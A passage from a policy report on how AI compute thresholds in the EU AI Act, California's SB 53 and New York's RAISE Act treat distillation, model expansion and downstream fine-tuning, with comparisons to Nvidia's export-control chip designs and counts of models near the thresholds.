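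Generating a student model's training data could be such a process, since the company could not offer the same student without it. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and a developer could argue that this exclusion covers a teacher model used only to write training data. None of the examples in the guidelines settles the question, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation.

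A student model is not covered even if its teacher is. The developer would have to assess the teacher's risks and secure it, but could release the student with only the lower tier's duties. A developer that already has a model in the upper tier would gain less from this than a developer with none.

Pistillo and Villalobos use the term "incognito" model for a teacher model that its developer never brings to market. They say this loophole's effectiveness depends heavily on whether regulators check compute reports and look for models that companies use only internally. A company that conceals a training run it must report is evading the law, which is different from arranging its work to stay below the threshold.

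### The American wording

California's SB 53 has much shorter counting rules. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the total includes compute from the original training run, any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and any other material change the developer makes to an earlier foundation model (a general model trained on broad data).

The statute clearly counts all stages of a single model's training together. A developer that trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later adds 4 × 10^25 more has crossed the American threshold of 10^26. The statute is less clear about a developer that merges two models, because it refers to only one original training run.

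SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples or teacher models. The list of what the total "shall include" may not be complete, so California could argue that some of this compute counts. But a developer could reply that generating a dataset is neither a training run nor a modification of a model. The case for counting compute spent on generating text is stronger in reinforcement learning, because the statute names reinforcement learning and the model's own attempts are part of that process.

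New York's amended RAISE Act also counts the original run together with later changes, as Morrison Foerster explains. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is almost the same as SB 53 but refers to "substantial" instead of "material" modifications, according to the July 2026 text her office published. Any difference in meaning would matter most for small updates to a model just below the threshold.

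As Alston & Bird describe it, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The 2026 amendment removed this rule when it brought the definition into line with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

If every amount of compute in the worked example is ten times larger, the teacher takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student takes 4 × 10^25. At the price assumed earlier, training the student costs about $70 million. The original act would have covered the student because that is above its $5 million cost limit, which corresponds to only about 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the amended act, the student is not a frontier model.

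California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has begun to train a frontier model, so a developer that keeps the teacher model in-house is still covered. If the developer also exceeds the law's revenue threshold, its safety framework must cover the risks of using the teacher internally. But it need not publish a transparency report for the student model, and the law encourages but does not require it to report safety incidents that involve models below the compute threshold.

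### How much compute can reuse save?

These rules matter more if a student model can match a much larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to as little as about a tenth.

Their evidence covers several techniques and varies in quality. In the most direct comparison of language models they cite, the best distilled models used 60% less training compute to match other models. They also cite student models much smaller than their teachers, such as TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than the language model BERT. But a smaller model may be worse than its teacher, and the difference in size doesn't show how much training compute was saved.

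Some of the largest compute savings come from software agents trained by reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", experienced agents guide a new one during its training. One kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and eventually surpassed it by 42%. "Reincarnation" reuses earlier agents to train a new one. It reduced the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. These agents learned specific tasks, so the results may not carry over to general-purpose models.

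If the estimated saving of 60% is right, the student in the example would achieve as much with 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training as it would with 10^25 FLOP and no teacher, which puts its abilities about level with those of a model at the EU threshold. If the estimated tenfold saving is right, its training would be equivalent to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the threshold and more than was used to train the teacher.

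Model expansion also reuses earlier training. A developer trains a small model and uses its parameters as part of a larger one, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76%. In one comparison, expanded models reached the same performance with about half the compute, and training the small model accounted for 1% of the total.

The 76% figure comes from an image model. In the same experiments, the saving was about 39% for a version of BERT and 60% for a small GPT model. All three models are far smaller than those near 10^25 FLOP, and developers may not save as much at that scale.

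If half of a run's compute could be saved, a run of just under 10^25 FLOP would achieve as much as an ordinary run of almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By the scaling formula used earlier, this would lower predicted loss by about 0.7%.

Expansion is less of a loophole than distillation in the EU. The EU counts both the small model's training and the later growth, as Pistillo and Villalobos correctly expected before the Commission published its guidelines. The developer therefore counts all the compute it used and gains only from using a more efficient method, as it would from better data or a better algorithm. With distillation, the student's total leaves out much of the compute behind its abilities.

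### Proposed corrections

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to deal with distillation and similar techniques. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the developer released the teacher. It could instead lower the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. Either rule would cover the student in the worked example. Only the lower threshold would cover a student of the same size whose teacher took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

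A rule that covered every model distilled from a large one could reach very small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos note that six people developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. A minimum cost, like New York's former limit of $5 million, would exempt most such projects, but it would also create a new threshold for developers to stay below.

The tenfold reduction is based on the largest saving from distillation. If distillation saves only 60% of training compute, a student trained with just over 10^24 FLOP performs like an ordinary model trained with about 2.5 × 10^24, yet it would face the duties meant for models above 10^25. Regulators would also have to decide how much model-generated data a model must be trained on to count as a student. Pistillo and Villalobos considered the plan manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models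 above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, but that number will have grown since.

One proposal for model expansion is a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 if regulators want to allow for the largest compute saving. A lower threshold for one efficient method is hard to justify unless regulators also lower it for others, since a developer could reach the same abilities through better data without facing the lower threshold.

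They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, which would be less strict than the current rules in the EU and California. Most fine-tuning takes less than 1%, and they wanted to separate this routine work from disguised retraining. At the time, Executive Order 14110 set the federal threshold but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

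The 15% figure rests on a reading of the Chinchilla results in which about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, enough to distinguish a real improvement from random variation. Liu and Gore's formula gives a similar reduction for the avoidable part of the loss, but only about 0.15% for the total loss. The 15% figure is therefore a weak basis for a legal boundary. It would also help developers near the threshold, since one that had used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could add almost 1.5 × 10^24 more without counting it.

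Erben and colleagues advise against separate rules for each technique. New methods can appear within a year, and any definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. They also oppose exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. They would rely on the Commission's power to designate smaller models that prove dangerous despite low cumulative compute.

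## When does modifying someone else's model make a company responsible for it?

Few companies train a large model from scratch. Many more take an existing one and train it further on their own data, for example to make it better at legal work or programming. When a company further trains its own model, the extra compute adds to that model's total. When it further trains another company's model, the regulatory duties could stay with the original provider, pass to the company that made the changes, or fall on nobody.

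The AI Act does not settle when modifying someone else's model makes a company responsible for it, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission tried to settle this in its 2025 guidelines with a test for downstream modifiers. These are companies that change someone else's model and do not act on its provider's behalf. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission borrowed the idea from EU product law, which can treat an old product as new after a major overhaul.

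### The one-third criterion

The Commission uses compute as an indicator of whether a modification is significant. A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original should expect to become a provider. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so a company modifying a model may have to estimate the original's. If it cannot, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. This fallback is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

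The fallback values are usually much stricter than the criterion. A company that modifies the 9 × 10^24 model without being able to estimate its compute faces a threshold 90 times lower than a company that knows the figure. Modifiers therefore have good reason to produce an estimate and to make it high.

The Commission's 30% margin for error appears to apply to both the compute used for the modification and the compute used to train the original model. If so, a modification reported as using exactly a third of the original model's compute could have used between 18% and 62% of it.

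### What a modifier has to do

The duties are light for a new provider whose model is outside the systemic-risk tier. It has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it used to make them. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative in the EU.

The duties are much heavier if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is too, so the modifier takes on all of that tier's duties, including notification. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

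The one-third line is therefore a steep notch for companies that build on the largest models. A company planning to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP using another 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37% of the original compute, can stay below one third and avoid every duty of the upper tier by cutting its training by a tenth. Researchers looking for bunching would have to plot modifications as a share of the original model's compute, because the threshold in FLOP differs for each original model.

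In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg predict that firms will arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers, and say that firms should do so.

### Why the line is relative

Training on a given dataset takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times the parameters. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the same change would count equally on a small model and a large one. For the model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, a third of the original compute is enough to train on another 5 trillion tokens.

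The one-third threshold treats two models equally only if their developers trained them on similar amounts of data. If one 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and another on 1.5 trillion, a modifier can train the first on another 5 trillion tokens before becoming responsible for it, but the second on only another 0.5 trillion.

A relative threshold also leaves the most room for changes to the largest models. A company could use 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without crossing the threshold. That is more than three times the compute that puts a new model in the upper tier, and it would cost about $57 million at the price assumed earlier.

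A company can stay below the threshold by choosing a larger model to modify. Using 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold, because it adds 37.5% to the original compute. The same modification adds only 15% to a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How the consultation draft differed

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, published in April 2025, proposed fixed compute thresholds for modifications. A company would have become a provider if it used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a model, a third of the draft's threshold for general-purpose models. If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the company would have taken on that tier's duties at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

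For a model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute threshold for becoming a provider rose a thousandfold between the draft and the final version. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, describes the threshold as unchanged, and Hacker and Holweg also read the draft as using a third of the original model's compute, but the draft's own figures contradict both readings.

The draft also had a rule for original models below 10^25 FLOP. If the compute for the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have entered the systemic-risk tier, provided it knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office explained that nobody would have assessed such an original for systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg praised the rule because it stopped companies from avoiding the upper tier by dividing development among themselves. The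 section on modifiers in the final version omits this rule.

The table applies both versions to five modifications, assuming that the modifier knows the original's compute.

| Original (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Share of original | Modifier's duties, draft | Modifier's duties, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 | 20% | Lower tier | None |
| 7 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 50% | Upper tier | Upper tier |
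| 9 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 32% | Upper tier | None |
| 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 30% | Upper tier | None |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 37% | Upper tier | Upper tier |

### Crossing 10^25 without crossing a third

In the table's third row, the modified model's total of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold for the systemic-risk tier, but on a literal reading of the final guidelines, nobody has that tier's duties. The modifier is not a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. The original provider's model still counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, because the lifecycle rule covers only work that the provider does itself or has others do on its behalf.

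This can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25. The ranking is also odd, because the modified model in the second row has a smaller total, 1.05 × 10^25, but falls in the upper tier. Its modifier crosses the one-third line and so, as a provider, must count the compute behind the weights it reused.

Several companies can also modify a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and three others each add 30% to the compute of the version they receive. The total rises to 6.5 × 10^24, then 8.45 × 10^24, then 1.1 × 10^25. The compute has more than doubled and passed the EU threshold, although none of the three modifiers added more than a third.

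That result depends on what "original model" means. If it means the first model in the chain, the second modifier added 39% and the third 51%, so both became providers. The guidelines do not specify which meaning applies, or whether to add up several rounds of training by the same modifier.

### What case-by-case assessment could change

These are interpretations of the text, and the Commission could reach different results. It calls one-third an indicative criterion, whereas the draft used it as a presumption, and the underlying test is still whether the model changed significantly. For the model of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could argue that the Act presumes any model above 10^25 FLOP has the most advanced capabilities, however many companies contributed to the total. It could also find that companies modifying a model in turn were acting on one another's behalf, or it could use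 its power of designation.

A company that modifies a model using 32% of the original compute could reasonably argue that it has not become a provider. The European Commission says in its online FAQ that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It adds that case-by-case assessment will always be necessary, so a company cannot rely on the figure completely.

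Control over the weights may matter as much as compute. Many companies fine-tune a model through its provider's online service and never hold the weights. In such cases, the Commission may decide that the original provider made the modification. The fine-tuning compute would then count towards that provider's total, so a customer's 6 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning could push a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the EU threshold.

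The AI Office has since published another FAQ that also links responsibility to the degree of modification and to operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office has mostly worked through technical discussions with companies. It expects these discussions to intensify now that it can impose fines, and it expects to use its formal powers when discussion fails. Outsiders may therefore learn little about how it resolves borderline cases.

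A company could become responsible for a model by branding it, regardless of any changes it makes. Hacker and Holweg argue, by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, that a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model. They say a company could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". The Commission's guidelines do not adopt the argument.

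### How much compute does it take to change a model?

The Commission justifies the one-third figure with an expectation that so much training will change a model significantly, and cites no experiments. The main competing figure is the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for fine-tuning in the United States, based on the smallest improvement in loss they consider detectable, about 2%. In their scaling formula, loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, so the necessary increase in compute is

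0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%. In the same formula, a third more compute lowers loss by 4.2%, about twice the detectable minimum. Liu and Gore's formula gives a reduction of only about 0.3% for a model near the EU threshold.

A 15% threshold for modifiers would cover the 32% modification and every step in the chain of 30% modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos would also add up separate rounds of fine-tuning, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting up its training.

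Both percentages make most sense for a modifier that gives a model additional general training. Targeted training can achieve more with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos show test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, two trained to follow instructions and one on mathematics. The fine-tuning always used less than 10% of the original compute, and it could have a large effect on narrow tasks. They also cite UL2R, a method that can greatly improve a model's performance on specific tasks for 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. AllenAI's preference training of Tülu 405B, described earlier, took about 0.001%.

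Small modifications can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, give the example of a model whose developer has trained it to refuse to help people acquire chemical weapons. Another company might be able to undo that training. Hacker and Holweg add that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", an unexpected and harmful change in a model's behaviour.

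A company can modify a model without training it further, for example by connecting it to a collection of documents or giving it standing instructions. Hacker and Holweg consider most such changes harmless, but make an exception for a system that retrieves documents from a nuclear oversight agency.

No compute threshold can single out these cases, whatever percentage it uses, because one low enough to cover the removal of safety training would also cover almost every harmless fine-tune.

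### A coding model built mostly by its modifier

When the Commission published its guidelines, it thought few modifications would cross the one-third threshold and described the criterion as primarily forward-looking. Within a year, at least one prominent product had exceeded the threshold by a wide margin.

In March 2026, the programming-tool company Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2. After users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from Kimi K2.5. By that figure, Cursor's own training used about three times the original compute, or nine times the one-third threshold.

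Moonshot described this work as continued pre-training and "high-compute" reinforcement learning, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor started again from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training took 85% of the compute budget, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. That is 5.7 times the original model's share.

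By a rough calculation, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 may both belong in the systemic-risk tier. Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a consultancy's blog post. By the usual formula, its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If K2.5 took at least as much, the total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and about 2 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5.

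These totals assume that Cursor's percentages refer to compute that the Commission would count. This is uncertain for reinforcement learning, because the compute used to generate answers appears to count towards the 10^25 threshold but not for models outside the upper tier.

Cursor could also argue that Composer is not a general-purpose model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method as specialising a strong general-purpose model for programming. The AI Office's draft guidelines said a model trained only on code might be too narrow for the rules to cover. But the final guidelines dropped that example, and Composer began with a general model's abilities. Hacker and Holweg reject an exception for coding models because a model that writes software can affect fields as different as medicine, finance and defence.

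Cursor says in its *Composer 2.5* announcement that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, so the one-third question will not arise for its next model.

### California's fixed line for fine-tuning

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have set fixed thresholds for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, it would have been a "covered model derivative".

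For an original model just above 10^26 operations, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30% of the original's compute, close to the Commission's one-third. For an original of 10^27, it would have been 3%. A fixed threshold therefore captures proportionally smaller modifications as models grow. The $10 million condition would have had no effect at the price assumed earlier, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $51 million. It would have started to matter once computing prices fell by about 80%.

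The bill left a larger gap than the EU rules did when the original model was below the main threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 operations would apparently not have counted, however much compute the fine-tuning used.

### Judging the modified model by its behaviour

A regulator could instead test whether the model itself has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose rating the original and the modified model in four cognitive domains and adding up the differences:

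d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o is the original model's level in a domain and a is the altered model's. Raising all four levels by half a point gives a distance of 2, as does raising one level by two points.

This measure works well when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each raise the same ability by half a point, the three distances add up to 1.5 points, which is also the distance between the first model and the last. A regulator that compared the first and last models would see the whole change, however many companies contributed to it.

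The study also considers comparing the two models' answers question by question. Its index adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.8 and expected agreement of 0.5, the index is 0.6. Identical, fully confident answers give an index of 1. This method can detect narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions are used. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability ratings because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform.

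The ratings have a serious weakness for safety. A modification that removes a model's training to refuse dangerous requests may leave its abilities unchanged, so the distance could be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave this for later work. The distance also doesn't show whether the model improved or got worse, so a model that became worse through compression could count as new.

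They set no threshold, which they regard as a policy choice, and accept that the testing could be moderately burdensome. Measuring compute instead would be less burdensome, if compute predicted changes in behaviour. To find out whether it does, they suggest applying one training method at a time, in varying amounts, to several models and measuring how much the models' abilities change. The answer will probably differ between methods, since some fine-tuning techniques are far more efficient than others. It will also depend on the aim, because adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

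Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a short risk review, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier below the threshold would still become a provider if the review revealed major risks, for example because the training data contained hate speech. This would cover dangerous changes that take little compute, but modifiers would do the review themselves and would have an incentive to find no major risks. Hacker and Holweg point out that modifiers may also be liable for harm under product liability and negligence law, whether or not they count as providers, which gives them some reason to review honestly.

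### The case for a high line

Most modifiers are unlike Cursor. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. It usually adjusts a model's existing abilities and rarely adds general new ones. A 1% threshold would cover many companies whose changes matter little, and the AI Office would struggle to supervise them.

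However, the one-third threshold is high only relative to the compute used to train the original model. At the price assumed earlier, crossing it costs about $5.7 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, but only about $57,000 for one trained with 10^23 FLOP. Small companies can therefore become providers too, although in the lower tier they only have to account for their own changes.

Williams and colleagues also urge caution about regulating modifiers directly. Modifiers are numerous and varied, and often know too little about the original model to find the risks they have created. The original developer usually has more money and expertise, but cannot predict every change that others will make. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and binding duties on original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes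 customers can make. They would regulate modifiers only where modifications could still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

Restrictions of this kind work best when the original developer keeps control of the weights. They also depend on that developer having a duty to consider such risks. In the EU, that duty applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier, so a company that adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may be modifying a model that nobody has had to assess for systemic risk.

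## Have AI companies already clustered below a line?

Chip makers have openly clustered below regulatory lines. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China according to their technical specifications, and Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has repeatedly designed products to fall just outside the restrictions. The evidence that companies have done the same with AI models is much weaker. Nobody appears to have published a test for bunching in training compute, and the public data are too sparse and imprecise to support one.

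### Slower connections: the A800 and H800

Under the export rule of October 2022, a company needed a licence to send China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. The government would normally refuse the licence. Exporters calculated performance by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

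Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. A chip that missed either one fell outside the rule, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connection without changing the processor. It began selling the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the connection speed fell from 600 to 400 GB/s while the other main specifications stayed virtually the same. The rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, but an Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 was below the threshold and could not be reprogrammed to reach it.

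Nvidia then did the same with its newer H100. It cut the connection speed of the Chinese version, the H800, by about half, to around 300 GB/s, according to early reports cited by DatacenterDynamics. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used the H800. Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

To train a large model, developers spread it over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slower connections leave chips idle. But Chinese buyers still got the full processing performance, and a slower connection makes little difference to work that fits on a few chips.

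### Slower processors: the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export rules, removed the condition on connection speed in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which blocked the A800 and H800. SemiAnalysis noted that the change also blocked several chips from Intel and AMD.

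Officials also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying many smaller chips and combining them, as Export Compliance Daily reported. The new rule therefore added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Together, the two measures work as follows:

| Processing performance | A data-centre chip needs a licence if its density is |
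|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any value |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | No density limit |

For some chips, the rule offered a lighter procedure, in which the exporter notified the government and waited up to 25 days for an answer.

Nvidia responded with three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures and reported that Nvidia already had samples. Analysts had plotted the H20 on charts of the restricted zone by 11 November 2023, six days before the new rule took effect.

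The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. That gives it a processing performance of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 line. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* puts its performance density at 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips of this performance.

The density limit also affected the chip's physical design. At a performance of 2,368, a chip needs an area of more than 740 square millimetres to stay below the limit of 3.2. The H20's reported density implies an area of about 817 square millimetres. Only 78 of the 144 processing blocks in the full design are active, so Nvidia met the limit by spreading modest computing power over a large chip.

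The new rule ignored connection speed, so Nvidia could raise it again. The H20 exchanges data at 900 GB/s, more than twice as fast as the A800. It also has fast memory, which neither rule counted. Fast memory helps because, when a language model writes text, the chip usually spends more time reading the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the three chips would run language models more than 20% faster than the H100, although the H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing speed.

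| Chip | Connection speed | Processing performance | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | Above 4,800 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | Above 4,800 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 300 GB/s | Above 4,800 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 2,368 | Free to export | Free to export |

The limits in the 2023 rule constrained training, because a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing speed of one H100, but they left Nvidia free to improve everything else. They also affected the RTX 4090, a graphics card designed for gamers rather than Chinese data centres, which was just over the line, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*.

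### Licences instead of specifications

The H20 met the published limits, but the Trump administration still halted its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

By 2026 attention had moved to the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Its processing performance is about 16,000, more than three times the 2023 limit, so every sale needs a licence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports to China had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

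China had its own import controls, and in August it approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

These approvals depended on the buyer, the number of chips and their location, as well as the chip itself. Nvidia therefore had less reason to design another weakened chip for China. Demand for such a chip had probably fallen too, since Chinese chips dominated the market by then.

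### How far the comparison with models goes

The chips show that a technology company can redesign a product around a limit within weeks, and that it will sacrifice whichever feature it needs least. They also show that a product designed to avoid a limit can fall well below it rather than just below it. The H20 was 1.3% below its limit, but the A800 was a third below the connection-speed limit, so a researcher who looked only at chips between 500 and 600 GB/s would have missed it.

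Nvidia had much more to lose than an AI developer near 10^25 FLOP does. It could not sell chips above the limit anywhere in China, while a provider can still sell a model above 10^25 FLOP in the EU if it meets the extra duties. Chip specifications are also public, and Nvidia had a strong incentive to advertise that its products complied. An AI developer can keep its training compute secret and gains little by explaining why it chose a particular figure.

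### How many models are near each threshold?

The fullest public list comes from Epoch AI, which had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It gives a figure for 25 of them:

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.25 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.25–2 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2–4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4–10 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |
| At least 10^25, but no figure | 8 |

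In the earlier worked example, bunching would empty the range from 10^25 to 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list has six models in that range, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Their developers trained them before the EU duties applied in August 2025, so they are not evidence against bunching. They are more useful for showing what the range looked like before developers had much reason to avoid it.

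Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they used more. Some better-documented models are also close to the threshold. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion used 7.9 × 10^24, and Meta's video model Movie Gen used slightly less than 10^25. Nobody has published a full count of the models just below the threshold.

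The same list has two models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok-3 is clearly above it at 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but the plausible range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below. The next largest is OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, so no model's estimate is within 30% below the threshold.

Far more models are above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative line for general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 that were probably above it in May 2025. This agrees with the July 2025 count mentioned earlier if that count's uncertain cases are included. However, Epoch AI's list of large-scale models starts at 10^23 FLOP, so it can't show a cluster just below. Its wider database covers smaller models but concentrates on notable ones, such as those widely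 used or often cited, and fewer than half of the 324 qualify as notable.

### What forecasts predict

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, a fifth of the median forecast of 165. To reach 165 by the forecast date, the number would have to grow by about 58% a year, to roughly 66 by the end of 2026. No public count is recent enough to show whether it is growing that fast.

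Epoch AI made the projection that Crowell & Moring cited, of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give about 106 models at the end of 2028, which is more than Kumar and Manning's median forecast but well inside their range. Epoch AI's own range is already wide for the start of 2027, from about 10 models if investment disappoints to about 80 if it booms.

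Kumar and Manning say their forecast may be too high, because the rules may deter some releases, or too low, because companies that modify a large model might also become subject to the rules. The second concern matters less now that only unusually large modifications count under the Commission's one-third criterion.

These forecasts could also help detect whether developers are avoiding the line. Epoch AI bases its projection on how training compute was distributed from 2010 to 2024, before the EU duties applied. If that pattern would have continued without the duties, finding fewer models just above 10^25 FLOP than projected would suggest avoidance. But the projection ranges from 10 to 80 models, which is too wide to show whether four or five are missing.

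### Have any developers said that a line influenced them?

A developer's statement that it deliberately kept a model below a threshold would be stronger evidence than a count of models below it, as such a statement was for the A800 chip. A statement that a model is below the threshold doesn't show that its developer kept it there on purpose.

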